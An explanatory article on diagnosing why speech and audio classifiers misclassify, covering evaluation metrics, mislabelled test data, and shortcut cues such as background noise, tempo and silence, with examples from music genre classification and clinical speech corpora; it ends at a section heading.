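# Debugging speech and audio classifiers: how to find out why a model misclassifies

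## What is a speech classifier, and when does it misclassify?

A speech classifier is a program that takes a recording of speech and gives it one label from a fixed list. A keyword spotter in a phone picks out a command such as "stop" or "left". An emotion classifier chooses among states such as anger and joy, and a speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Nearly all current systems are neural networks. Developers collect labeled recordings and adjust the network's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, so nobody writes down rules for telling the classes apart. A misclassification is an output that differs from the label in the data. That label may be wrong, so not every misclassification is a mistake by the model.

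### One command, from sound to label

Much of the research on small classifiers uses the public corpus that Warden (2018) described in *Speech Commands*. Its second version holds 105,829 utterances of 35 English words by 2,618 speakers, with each utterance lasting a second or less. Volunteers recorded themselves on their own phones and laptops while a web page showed them words in random order. Software trimmed each clip to its loudest second and threw out near-silent clips. Then one paid worker per clip typed the word they heard, and Warden discarded every clip where that word did not match the one the volunteer had been shown. Warden included some words because they are easy to confuse with others, such as "tree", which sounds like "three".

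A recording of a speaker saying "three" is a waveform, with 16,000 numbers for one second of sound. Most systems first turn it into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy as brightness. *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings. A 25-millisecond window moves along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps, and at each step the program measures the energy in 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low frequencies than at high ones, roughly as human hearing is. One second of sound becomes about 98 columns of 128 values. In the spectrogram of "three", the vowel appears as bright horizontal stripes and the "th" as a faint smear at high frequencies. "Tree" has a short burst in place of the smear, so most of the difference between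 the two words is in a few columns near the start.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) can then pass small pattern detectors over the picture, layer after layer. Alternatively, a self-supervised encoder does the early work. This is a network such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, pretrained on unlabelled speech, which outputs a list of several hundred numbers for each short slice of the recording. A small classifier averages those lists and works from the average. Both routes end in one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

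$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With only three classes, and logits of 3.2 for "tree", 2.9 for "three" and 0 for "eight", the probabilities are 0.56, 0.42 and 0.02. The program outputs the class with the highest probability, "tree", which is an error because the speaker said "three". Raising the logit for "three" or lowering the logit for "tree" by a little over 0.3 would have made the output correct.

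### Counting the errors

Accuracy is the share of test utterances whose output matches the label. A confusion matrix shows where the rest went, with a row for each true label and a column for each output. Here is an invented test with 100 clips of "three" and 50 of "tree":

| Label | Output "three" | Output "tree" |
|---|---|---|
| "three" | 90 | 10 |
| "tree" | 15 | 35 |

Accuracy is 125 out of 150, or 83%. For the class "tree", precision is the share of "tree" outputs that are right (35 of 45, or 78%), and recall is the share of "tree" clips that the model finds (35 of 50, or 70%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.74. F1 is useful because a model that output "three" every time would still reach 67% accuracy on this test, but its F1 for "tree" would be zero.

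Other systems give each recording a single score and accept it if the score is above a decision threshold. Suppose five clips containing a wake word score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clips without it score 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the system wrongly rejects one of the five clips with the wake word and wrongly accepts one of the five without it. The two error rates are equal, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.68 removes the false acceptance but causes a second false rejection. AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct against false acceptances, doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It equals the chance that a random clip with the wake word scores higher than a random clip without it. Here that happens in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

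All of these numbers depend on the test setup. Warden's baseline network scored 88.2% on a task with twelve equally common classes: ten commands, "unknown word" and "silence". On a continuous ten-minute stream, which also requires finding where each word starts, it identified only 46% of the words correctly. *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Robust and Efficient Keyword Spotting* (2026) reports 99.63% on the same corpus for the easier task of telling "yes" from "no".

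In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard CNN on mel-spectrograms and reached 82.75% accuracy on the full list of 35 words. They then generated speech from the classifier to look for why it got the other 17.25% wrong. In January 2026, Han and colleagues reached 98.3%, level with the 2025 model in their comparison, and the top score they list is 98.9%, from 2024. The official test split has 11,005 clips, according to *From Masking to Merging* (2026), so 98.3% accuracy leaves about 187 errors, while 82.75% would leave about 1,900. The difference between 98.3% and 98.9% is 66 clips. With so few errors left, it becomes important to check how many are real errors.

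### Wrong labels and ambiguous recordings

An error can come from a wrong label, an ambiguous recording, an unfamiliar speaker, a change of microphone or background noise, or a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but is not part of what the model should recognise. It makes sense to check the labels first, because a person can do this without examining the model's internals.

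Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten well-known test sets, including the evaluation set of AudioSet, a large collection of audio clips labelled with sound events. They used a model to assign class probabilities to each clip without training on that clip, and flagged clips where another label looked much more likely than the given one. Five paid workers judged each flagged clip, which counted as mislabelled if fewer than three agreed with the given label. Of the 307 flagged clips, 275 were mislabelled by this standard, or 1.35% of the 20,371 clips in the set. This is a lower bound, because nobody listened to the clips that weren't flagged. *AudioSet-R* (2025) finds that AudioSet's labelling errors are most common among human sounds and musical instruments, where classes nest inside broader classes.

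Other collections look worse, though the counts measure different things. When annotators rechecked clips for the sound collection described in *FSD50K* (2020), they rejected 5.7% of 13,681 labels and added at least one missing label to 50.9% of 11,847 clips. Most of those clips went into the evaluation set after correction, so the figures reflect the errors that remain after one round of human checking, not those in the released set. Sometimes the list of classes is at fault. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *VGGSounder* that a popular audio-visual test set had "dog barking" and "dog bow-wow" as separate classes, which no model can reliably tell apart.

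*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates that 97.1% of the labels are correct in a test of whether a telephone speaker has finished their turn. A model that scored far above that would have to be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The estimate is based on one listener's judgements of 197 clips, and three of those judgements turned out to be wrong. This limit matters little so far, because the best model on the test scores 86.13%.

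The speaker verification contests reviewed in *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) are at the other extreme. The organisers checked by hand the 232 pairs of recordings on which all the leading systems of 2022 and 2023 disagreed with the label. Of the 16 pairs labelled as the same speaker, 12 were mislabelled. Some came from siblings and others from different people with the same name. These 12 pairs are only 0.006% of the 208,008 in the test, too few to move the overall score, but they are three quarters of the same-speaker pairs that every one of those systems appeared to miss. An engineer who reviews a good model's errors will therefore find wrong labels far more often than the overall rate suggests.

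Warden does not report how many wrong labels remain in Speech Commands after its single check. If one label in 200 were wrong, the official test split would have 55 mislabeled clips, nearly a third of the number of errors that a model with 98.3% accuracy makes on it.

Listening to every clip is slow, so software can put the ones most likely to be mislabelled first. Gonzalez-Jimenez, Gröger and colleagues (2025) do this in *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio* by running each clip through a pretrained encoder and ranking it by how close it lies to clips of its own class compared with clips of other classes. When they randomly swapped 5% of the labels in a set of environmental sounds, the ranking cut the reviewing work by about 95% on average. Real mistakes are harder to find. Average precision, which is 1 when every wrong label ranks above every correct one, was 0.93 for the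 random swaps but only 0.18 for known mislabellings in a music genre collection. Human annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so their errors are less obvious than a random swap that labels a dog as rain.

Some recordings have no single right answer. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) covers 6,902 acted clips with five listener votes each. Single votes matched the emotion the actor intended 66% of the time, and all five listeners agreed on 1,792 clips. In *VoiceNet* (2026), three experts marked whether a given emotion was present in a voice. They were unanimous on 32.7% of items, compared with the 25% expected if they had answered at random. Such disagreement doesn't necessarily explain a model's poor scores. Across 40 emotions in *VoiceNet*, the correlation between expert unanimity and model performance was 0.02.

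### New speakers, new rooms and shortcuts

The remaining causes are differences between the training recordings and the recording being classified. Kucharski et al. (2026), in *Google Speech Commands benchmarks tests with new dataset extension*, retested four published families of keyword spotters on 3,710 new recordings by 106 non-native speakers of English. Most still performed well, but the older and simpler networks did markedly worse. The new recordings differ from the old ones in both accent and recording conditions, so the drop in performance alone does not show which of the two caused it.

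The VoxCeleb organisers tested such changes separately and together. Their baseline system had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.47% on ordinary pairs of recordings. The EER rose to 4.50% when the same-speaker pairs were recorded at different ages, to 3.25% when the recordings of different speakers shared the same background noise, and to 9.27% with both changes. The best systems of 2022 had EERs of just over 2% in the hardest condition. A change of domain raised the EER far more. Another baseline, trained only on the original data, went from 1.29% on the contest's first test set to 16.88% on a set from a new domain.

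The result with shared background noise suggests the system may be using a shortcut. If it has more trouble telling two speakers apart when they are recorded in the same room, it is probably treating some of the room's sound as part of the voice.

### Why diagnosis became harder

Older speech systems consisted of separate stages run in sequence. One stage computed features that engineers had designed, and another classified them. A command recogniser might also have a stage in between that proposed speech sounds. If "three" came out as "tree", an engineer could check each stage's output in turn. If the proposed sounds already included a "t", the later stages had not introduced it.

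End-to-end training adjusts all the parameters of the system together, using only the error in the final output. According to Soomro and colleagues, this helped because the old division into stages reflected researchers' beliefs about speech, some of which were wrong. For instance, the speech recognition component turned out not to need much tuning for classifying utterances by their role in a dialogue. In identifying which language someone is speaking, end-to-end models did well when training and test recordings had similar acoustics, but systems with a separate intermediate step did better when the acoustics differed. End-to-end training also makes diagnosis harder, because an engineer can print out any number inside the network, but nobody decided in advance what that number should represent. Soomro and colleagues' own classifier falls between the two approaches, because its spectrogram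 is a fixed computation that anyone can inspect and only the CNN after it is learned.

Debugging a speech classifier means finding a cause of its errors that someone can test and repair, because a neural network has no single faulty line of code to change. For example, "the model outputs 'tree' for 'three' when the microphone loses the high frequencies" is specific enough to test, unlike "the model is bad at 'three'". If it is correct, filtering those frequencies out of correctly classified clips should produce new errors, and training on filtered clips as well could reduce them. The right repair depends on the cause. More training recordings will help with an unfamiliar accent but not with a mislabelled test clip. Soomro and colleagues suspected that variation between speakers caused many of their classifier's errors. To test that, one could add recordings from more speakers while keeping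 the total amount of training data the same, and count how many of the errors disappear.

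## Why can accuracy not show which cues a model uses?

The VoxCeleb organisers found signs of a shortcut only because they built a special test with shared background noise. Ordinary test sets tend not to reveal shortcuts because researchers shuffle a collection of recordings, train on most of them and test on the rest. If most clips labelled "angry" in an emotion corpus come from a studio with a faint hum, the hum will accompany anger about as often in the test clips as in the training clips. A model that outputs "angry" whenever the hum is present will therefore score well on both. Testing on held-out clips can show that a model has memorised individual recordings, but it can't show that a model relies on the hum, because accuracy only measures how many outputs match the labels.

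The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations created by data collection from those that exist in the world. The studio hum is the first kind, but background noise would predict shouting even in a perfectly representative sample, because people raise their voices in noisy places. A model can use either as a shortcut. Training rewards any cue that helps match the labels, and according to the survey, models tend to pick up the unwanted cue when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended one. A steady hum probably has both advantages over tone of voice.

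### Clever Hans

The name "Clever Hans effect" comes from a horse in Germany at the start of the twentieth century, whose story Sturm retells in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*. Anyone could ask Hans to add, subtract or multiply, and he would tap out the answer with his hoof. Without knowing it, people tended to bow slightly as they asked and to straighten up when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to start and stop tapping in response to those movements. He failed when he was blindfolded or when nobody present knew the answer.

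Oskar Pfungst discovered this through experiments in which he kept the questions the same and changed how people asked them, as Sturm and Flexer (2023) point out in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*. He did not rely on counting correct answers, since asking a thousand more questions in the usual way would only have produced more correct taps.

Similar cues can stay hidden in a dataset for a long time. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a well-known image recognition contest in which many horse pictures carried a copyright tag. A classifier could use the tag to recognise "horse", and neither the organisers nor the participants noticed this for years.

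### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 clips, half labelled "angry" and half "calm". In 900 clips, background hum matches the label: angry clips have it and calm clips don't. In the other 100, this pattern is reversed. Model A is right on 90% of the matching clips and 90% of the conflicting ones. Model B relies heavily on the hum.

| | Cue agrees (900 clips) | Cue conflicts (100 clips) | Accuracy on this test | Accuracy with equal numbers of each kind |
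|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 right (90%) | 90 right (90%) | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 882 right (98%) | 18 right (18%) | 90% | 58% |

If $s$ is the share of clips where the cue agrees with the label, $a$ the accuracy on those clips and $c$ the accuracy on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)\,c$$

The test measures only the left-hand side. With $s = 0.9$ and an accuracy of 90%, $c$ could be anything from 0% (if $a$ is 100%) to 100% (if $a$ is about 89%). If the cue agrees with the label in every clip, the test contains no information about $c$.

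A more detailed metric doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the conflicting clips and each model's errors divide evenly between the two classes. Both models then get 450 of the 500 "angry" clips and 450 of the 500 "calm" clips right, so their confusion matrices, precision, recall and F1 are identical. EER and AUC also pool all the clips, so they may not show the difference either. Detectors of synthetic speech can have similar EERs while using different cues, and equally accurate models can misclassify different clips.

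Reporting accuracy separately for clips with and without the hum would show that Model B relies on it. But someone would first have to suspect that the hum matters and label the clips that contain it.

Accuracy measured on a limited number of clips is also uncertain. If a model makes 10 errors on 1,000 clips, its measured error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit such a count, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A second model with 15 errors is therefore not clearly worse. The interval is wider for smaller groups, so 10 errors on 100 conflicting clips fit a true rate from about 5% to 18%. And if only 10 of the 1,000 clips had a conflicting cue, a model could get all of them wrong and still score 99%. Adding clips from the same collection would narrow the intervals, but Models A and B would still tie at 90%.

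Sturm and Flexer show that a classifier can perform far better than chance without revealing which cues it uses. They trained seven simple classifiers on BALLROOM, a set of 698 half-minute music excerpts labelled with dance styles such as waltz and tango. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 72%, compared with 12% to 16% for guessing. They put the probability that random guessing would reach a recall of even 0.6 at less than one in $10^{86}$. They conclude only that the classifiers had learned something about BALLROOM, since the results do not show whether the classifiers had learned to recognise rhythm.

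### Sturm's two genre classifiers

In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) examined what two of the best genre classifiers of the time were recognising. Both used GTZAN, a public set of 1,000 thirty-second excerpts with 100 in each of ten genres. The first system combined thousands of simple rules about the spectrum, such as whether a particular value is above a threshold. The second measured how quickly the energy in each frequency band rises and falls, and chose the genre whose training excerpts could best reproduce those measurements. Sturm ran ten trials with different divisions of the data, so each system classified every excerpt ten times. Average accuracy was 78% for the first system and 82% for the second, compared with 10% for guessing.

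He started with the errors that recurred in all ten trials. Of the 100 disco excerpts, the first system mislabelled ten the same way in every trial, and the second did so with twelve. Some of these errors are understandable. In one "disco" excerpt, Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer sing slowly over piano and strings, with no drums or bass line. Others are harder to excuse. The first system always labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as rock, and the second always labelled "Kung Fu Fighting" as hip hop. The training data changed from trial to trial, so one unlucky training set can't explain these errors. They are still the weakest part of the evidence, because a system that recognised genre imperfectly would also repeat some mistakes.

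Next, Sturm passed "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song, through a bank of 94 narrow filters, each of which he could switch on or off. Both systems labelled the song as country, but by changing the filter settings he got the first system to give it all ten genre labels and the second to give it eight. Many of the changes sounded minor, and people can easily recognise country music on a cheap radio. The experiment shows that the balance of frequencies could change the label while the genre stayed the same. It doesn't measure how often everyday equalisation would cause an error, because Sturm was looking for settings that changed the label.

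For the last experiment, Sturm had a program combine four random loops from the 1,198 that came with Apple's GarageBand software and keep the mix only if the system being tested was very confident of its genre. For the first system, that meant a probability above 0.999. About one random mix in five passed. Sturm took one mix per genre from each system, 20 in total, and played them to 20 people who had just identified the genres of ten real excerpts without a mistake. On average, they matched the system's label on 1.85 of the 20 mixes, when guessing would give 2. Nobody matched more than four. The second system's "reggae" mix contained a loud banjo, and 18 of the 20 listeners called it country.

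The experiment with random loops shows that a near-certain score is not a sign that the music has the features people associate with the genre. Failing on these loops does not prove that a system fails to recognise genre in ordinary songs, because the loops are not real music and a classifier might behave sensibly on songs but not on sounds unlike anything in its training data. Sturm argues, however, that testing more real songs would not reveal what the system has learned about a genre. If a horse can tap out the sum of two numbers, he writes, it is more useful to ask which sums make five. None of the three experiments identifies the cue that the systems used.

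### The "horse" test

Sturm developed the approach into a general procedure in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), which applied two experiments to three systems. In *On horses in MIR* (2014), a post to a conference mailing list, Sturm explained that a "horse" is a system that appears to perform a remarkable human feat but works by using irrelevant characteristics of the data.

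The tester chooses a kind of change that should not affect the right answer, such as mild filtering, and confirms with human listeners that it doesn't. The tester then "deflates" the score by altering correctly classified recordings until the outputs become wrong, and "inflates" it by altering misclassified recordings until the outputs become right. If both work, the score depends on something that listeners consider irrelevant. According to Sturm and Flexer, filtering was enough to push genre classifiers down to chance and up to 100%, although listeners could hear the filtering and the genre was still clear to them. The tester uses the labels to decide when to stop altering a recording, so neither figure estimates how the system would do on music filtered without checking the system's outputs.

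Comparing the effects of different changes to the audio can also narrow down the cue. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, tested a neural network that classified 190 of 206 BALLROOM test clips correctly. Raising or lowering the pitch by as much as 16% made little difference. Changing the speed by at most 6% without changing the pitch could either reduce accuracy to chance or correct all 16 errors. Speeding up the cha-cha clips by an average of 3.7 beats per minute made the network label most of them as tango.

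The explanation is that the music in BALLROOM comes from a website for ballroom dancers, and competition rules prescribe a tempo for each dance, such as 120 to 128 beats per minute for cha-cha and 124 to 132 for tango. Sturm built a classifier that used only each clip's tempo, after halving or doubling it for certain dances, and it matched the labels about as well as the network did. Halving and doubling required knowing the label, so the classifier was not usable in practice, but it showed how much information tempo carries. In a later experiment in the same paper, Sturm played the network bursts of noise at different regular rates, with no music. The network assigned certain ranges of rates to certain dances with high confidence. For jive, quickstep and tango, these ranges overlapped the tempos in the training data, or half or double those tempos.

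A model can even use a cue that people cannot hear. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, studied genre classifiers whose input included frequencies below 20 Hz, the lower limit of human hearing. They removed those frequencies from the GTZAN test clips and checked that they could hear no difference. One classifier's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 31.6%. More elaborate versions lost less, but all lost at least 18 percentage points. No definition of genre includes sounds that nobody can hear, so most of the first classifier's apparent skill came from something else in the recordings.

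### A benchmark with a known shortcut

In those studies, researchers had to find an unwanted cue in data that someone else had collected. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) added one deliberately. They took sounds such as coughs and animal calls from five public collections and mixed each with an unrelated background, like church bells or a vacuum cleaner. In each five-second mix, the background is 8 decibels quieter than the main sound, a typical difference in noisy everyday places. Every class of main sound has four possible backgrounds. The researchers generated 50,116 mixes and kept 16,378 after annotators rated how clearly the two sounds could be told apart.

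The benchmark tests few-shot classification, in which a model must learn new classes from one or five labelled examples of each and then classify ten more clips per class. In the matched tasks, each class has the same backgrounds in the examples and in the clips to classify. In the shifted tasks the pairings change, and a background may turn up with several classes, so it no longer points to the right answer. The main sounds come from the same classes in both. These are some of the results with five examples per class:

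| Encoder and classification method | Matched backgrounds | Shifted backgrounds | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, ATL-Net | 80.5% | 68.9% | 11.6 |
| Small CNN, DN4 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 7.9 |
| CLAP, BPA | 96.4% | 86.9% | 9.5 |
| CLAP, ECPE | 96.7% | 93.0% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio, Hela-VFA | 94.7% | 80.1% | 14.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio, Proto-LP | 98.2% | 96.7% | 1.5 |

The first two rows are a real but less extreme version of Models A and B. The two methods would look equal on an ordinary test, and only the change of backgrounds separates them. Large pretrained encoders did not remove the problem. Results still depended heavily on the method that turned the encoder's output into a class, both with CLAP, which was trained on pairs of sounds and text descriptions, and with Qwen2-Audio, a language model with 7 billion parameters that accepts audio. Abu Ayoub and colleagues traced this to the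 vector, or list of numbers, that an encoder produces for a clip. A different background mostly changed the vector's length, not its direction, so methods that compare absolute distances treated a new background as a new class. In one of the deeper CNNs, the background also affected the direction.

For many methods, the drop was larger with more examples. With the small CNN, a standard method that compares each clip with the average of the examples fell by 2.3 points with one example per class and by 10.8 points with five. The researchers suggest that extra examples with the same backgrounds can reinforce the link between background and class. They also state that every method has a gap at every number of examples, but in their results three methods on the small CNN scored marginally higher on the shifted tasks with only one example.

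Accuracy could fall on the shifted tasks simply because unfamiliar noise makes sounds harder to recognise. To check this, Abu Ayoub and colleagues kept the noise in the examples the models learned from but removed the background from the clips to be classified. Accuracy rose above the shifted level but stayed below the matched level. If the background only made sounds harder to recognise, accuracy without it should have been at least as high as in the matched condition, so the matching background was probably helping the models find the answer. The check isn't perfect, because clean clips also differ from the noisy examples. The sizes of the falls apply only to these mixes, in which the researchers chose how closely to link background and class. The link in a speech corpus could be weaker or stronger.

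### Does a test set from another source solve the problem?

Replying to Sturm on the mailing list, Thibault Langlois argued that the problem lay mostly in the datasets. He wrote that a system trained on one very large collection would be less likely to be a "horse" if it also did well on a completely separate one. This is reasonable when the shortcut comes from how people collected the first set, since another team's recordings are unlikely to contain the same studio hum.

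The genre experiments partly support him. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues repeated their tests after removing 70 duplicated or distorted recordings from GTZAN and making sure that no artist appeared in both the training and the test data. A classifier that used only inaudible frequencies, those below 20 Hz, had scored 60.4% with a random division but scored 22.5% with the cleaner one. Much of the inaudible information had therefore identified particular recordings or artists. The cleaner division also gave a more realistic score for the full classifier, 55.0%, but that score did not reveal that the classifier still depended on inaudible frequencies. Filtering them out reduced the score to 22.4%.

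The second source can also share the shortcut. More than a decade after BALLROOM, other researchers downloaded 3,484 further recordings from the same website. Sturm and Flexer tested their seven classifiers on this newer set without retraining them, and accuracies ranged from 62% to 68%, compared with 66% to 72% before. The same classifiers had lost their accuracy on the original test clips when Sturm and Flexer changed the tempo, so the small drop on the newer set is not good evidence that they generalise. The new recordings probably had the same link between tempo and label, because the dancers' website still sold music for competitions with prescribed tempos. Downloading from the same website again is a weak test of a second source, but even truly independent collections will share correlations that exist in the world.

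If accuracy falls on the new data, the cause is still unknown, as it was with Kucharski and colleagues' recordings of non-native speakers. A separate collection can expose a dependence that the first test hid, but finding out what the model depends on requires changing one property while keeping the others fixed, as Sturm did with tempo and pitch.

### Is a shortcut harmless if it also holds in use?

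In his account for general readers, Sturm notes that a "horse" may be completely sufficient for a particular application. Someone who sorts music for dance competitions, for example, could be happy with a program that measures tempo. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a related point about a classifier that tells land birds from water birds by the scenery. The scenery is a shortcut for recognising birds, but it would be the relevant cue for classifying habitats. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what people want the model to do.

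In the invented example, Model B's accuracy is $0.18 + 0.80s$, where $s$ is the share of clips in which the hum agrees with the label. If $s$ is 0.95 in use, Model B reaches 94% and beats Model A, which stays at 90%. If $s$ drops to 0.7, Model B reaches only 74%. The choice between them therefore depends on the value of $s$ where people use the product, and a developer can't estimate that without knowing that the hum matters.

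The average also does not show whose clips the model gets wrong. Of Model B's 100 errors on the original test, 82 fall on the 100 clips where the cue conflicts with the label. Suppose those clips come from calm people who have a noisy fan at home. Model B would classify them as angry about four times out of five, while Model A would be wrong about one time in ten.

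## Can the model still succeed when the speech is removed?

Model B in the invented example relied so heavily on a background hum that it would probably have done well on recordings with no voice in them. Researchers can test for such cues without knowing what they are by removing the speech from every recording and checking whether a classifier can still predict the labels from what is left.

Researchers first locate the speech using a time-stamped transcript or a program called a voice activity detector. They cut it out and join the remaining pieces into one clip, which keeps the original recording's label. Researchers usually call these clips silence, but they contain room noise, microphone hiss, breathing and any speech the detector missed. They then train a new classifier on clips from some speakers and test it on clips from others. If it predicts the labels much better than chance,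 the classes differ in something besides the speech.

### Alzheimer's disease in the Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. People with the disease and healthy older people describe the same picture to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used time-stamped transcripts to divide the recordings into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. They kept one recording per participant, so that nobody appeared in both the training and test data.

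For each kind of audio, they fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, training the pretrained encoder further together with a small classifier. They measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Then they repeated the experiment after reducing steady background noise and bringing all recordings to the same peak volume.

| Audio used for training and testing | Original recordings | After noise reduction |
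|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% |

On the original recordings, silence gave better results than speech. The 63.1% after noise reduction is about what a model would score by always answering "Alzheimer's", since 168 of the 267 participants had the disease, so it isn't evidence that any of the cue remained. Noise reduction left the length of the silences unchanged, so long pauses are unlikely to explain the 98.9%. The cue was probably the steady noise or the recording volume, but Liu and colleagues corrected both at once, so we can't tell which from their experiment. *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025) also lists traffic, buzzers, ringing phones and caregivers' voices among the background sounds, but a filter for steady noise would leave most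 of those in.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelling each clip with the diagnosis of the person being interviewed. It was right 83.1% of the time. Since the interviewers were not the patients, the classifier was probably using something that both voices in a recording shared, such as background noise. Liu and colleagues do not report whether any of the interviewer clips came from training sessions. If some did, the classifier could have matched those clips to their sessions by the sound of the room, and 83.1% would be too high.

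Interviewers may also speak differently to people with dementia. In *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025), one model did about as well when trained on interviewers' speech alone as when trained on both speakers. Interviewer behavior is a weaker explanation for the Pitt result, because a classifier trained only on participants could not have learned how interviewers talk to patients.

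The same tests gave the expected results on a Mandarin collection in which people did the same picture task. Accuracy was 81% on full recordings, 64.1% on interviewers' speech and 57.3% on silence. Always answering "healthy" would be right for 59% of the whole collection. The silence result comes from only 65 recordings, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 45% to 69%. This rules out a cue as strong as the one in the Pitt corpus, but the test could have missed a weaker one.

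Organisers of two research contests had already made denoised versions of the Pitt recordings with roughly equal numbers of patients and healthy people. Classifiers using only the silences reached 56.7% accuracy on one version and 61.3% on the other. With 235 recordings, 61.3% is somewhat better than guessing, so noise reduction may not have removed the whole cue. The detector that found the silences may also have left some speech in them.

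### Dysarthria, depression and Parkinson's disease

Researchers had found the same problem in recordings of dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speaking. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) tested seven classification methods on two popular collections, holding out one speaker at a time. On TORGO, five methods were at least 20 percentage points more accurate on the parts without speech than on the speech. One of them classified 71.1% of speakers correctly from the speech and 100% from the parts without it. On UA-Speech, six of the seven methods classified at least 84% of speakers correctly from the parts without speech.

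The likely reason is that the recordings of dysarthric speakers were noisier. Schu and colleagues estimated that in UA-Speech, speech was on average 3.7 decibels stronger than the noise for healthy speakers, but 7.6 decibels weaker than the noise for dysarthric speakers. TORGO had a smaller gap in the same direction.

The silence in these experiments may still contain some speech, because speech detectors work less well on people whose speech is hard to understand. *Interpretable Deep Learning Model for the Detection and Reconstruction of Dysarthric Speech* (2019) describes removing silence for such speakers as very inaccurate. Leftover speech could raise a score on silence, but it can't easily explain why five methods did so much better on silence than on the speech.

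In September 2026, Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, extended the test to five clinical collections. They trained the same type of classifier on full recordings, on the first second of each recording and on the parts without speech, both before and after noise reduction. They used about 80% of the speakers for training and the rest for testing. They tried two sets of hand-designed acoustic measurements and the output of wav2vec 2.0. Their score is a weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class with larger classes counting for more. These are the results with wav2vec 2.0:

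| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Full recording | Silence | Denoised silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often works as well as full recordings. The conclusion holds better for some of the collections than for others.

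MDVR-KCL does not fit this pattern. On the original recordings, scores were lower for silence than for full audio with all three kinds of input. With one set of hand-designed measurements, the scores were 0.52 for silence and 0.87 for full audio, as one would expect if the useful information were in the speech. After noise reduction, the same measurements gave the opposite result, with 0.87 for silence and 0.73 for full audio. The dataset has only 37 speakers, about seven of them in the test group, so a few people could account for either result.

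The DAIC-WOZ scores look less impressive next to a simple baseline. Of its 275 participants, 209 were not depressed. A program that always answered "not depressed" would have a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Its F1 for the depressed class would be zero. The weighted average is

$$0.76 \times 0.86 + 0.24 \times 0 \approx 0.66$$

With the larger set of hand-designed measurements, the classifier scored 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 on silence. The two scores match because neither is better than always giving the same answer, so they are not evidence for or against a shortcut. The 0.74 with wav2vec 2.0 is above that baseline, but the margin is small for a test group of about 55 people.

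TORGO has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. The difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is therefore meaningless. The high score on silence would also be weak evidence on its own, but Schu and colleagues found the same thing when they tested every speaker in turn. The cue in TORGO is apparently not just loudness, because the score on silence was 0.92 when Jouaiti and Ma brought the recordings to the same average level.

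The NeuroVoz results are harder to interpret. Its organisers state that they recorded everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment, yet scores on silence ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 across the three kinds of input, close to the 0.69 to 0.75 for full recordings. The room may have differed in some unnoticed way. Alternatively, the "silence" could have included quiet or slurred speech, because Jouaiti and Ma set their detector to accept only sounds that it rated as very likely to be speech. The test on the first second cannot show which explanation is right, because only 10% of the NeuroVoz recordings had no speech in that second, compared with 85% in TORGO.

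UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict where each recording took place. It scored 0.89 from silence. A classifier for stuttering could use the recording site as a shortcut only if people who stutter and people who don't were recorded at different sites.

### What a high score on silence proves

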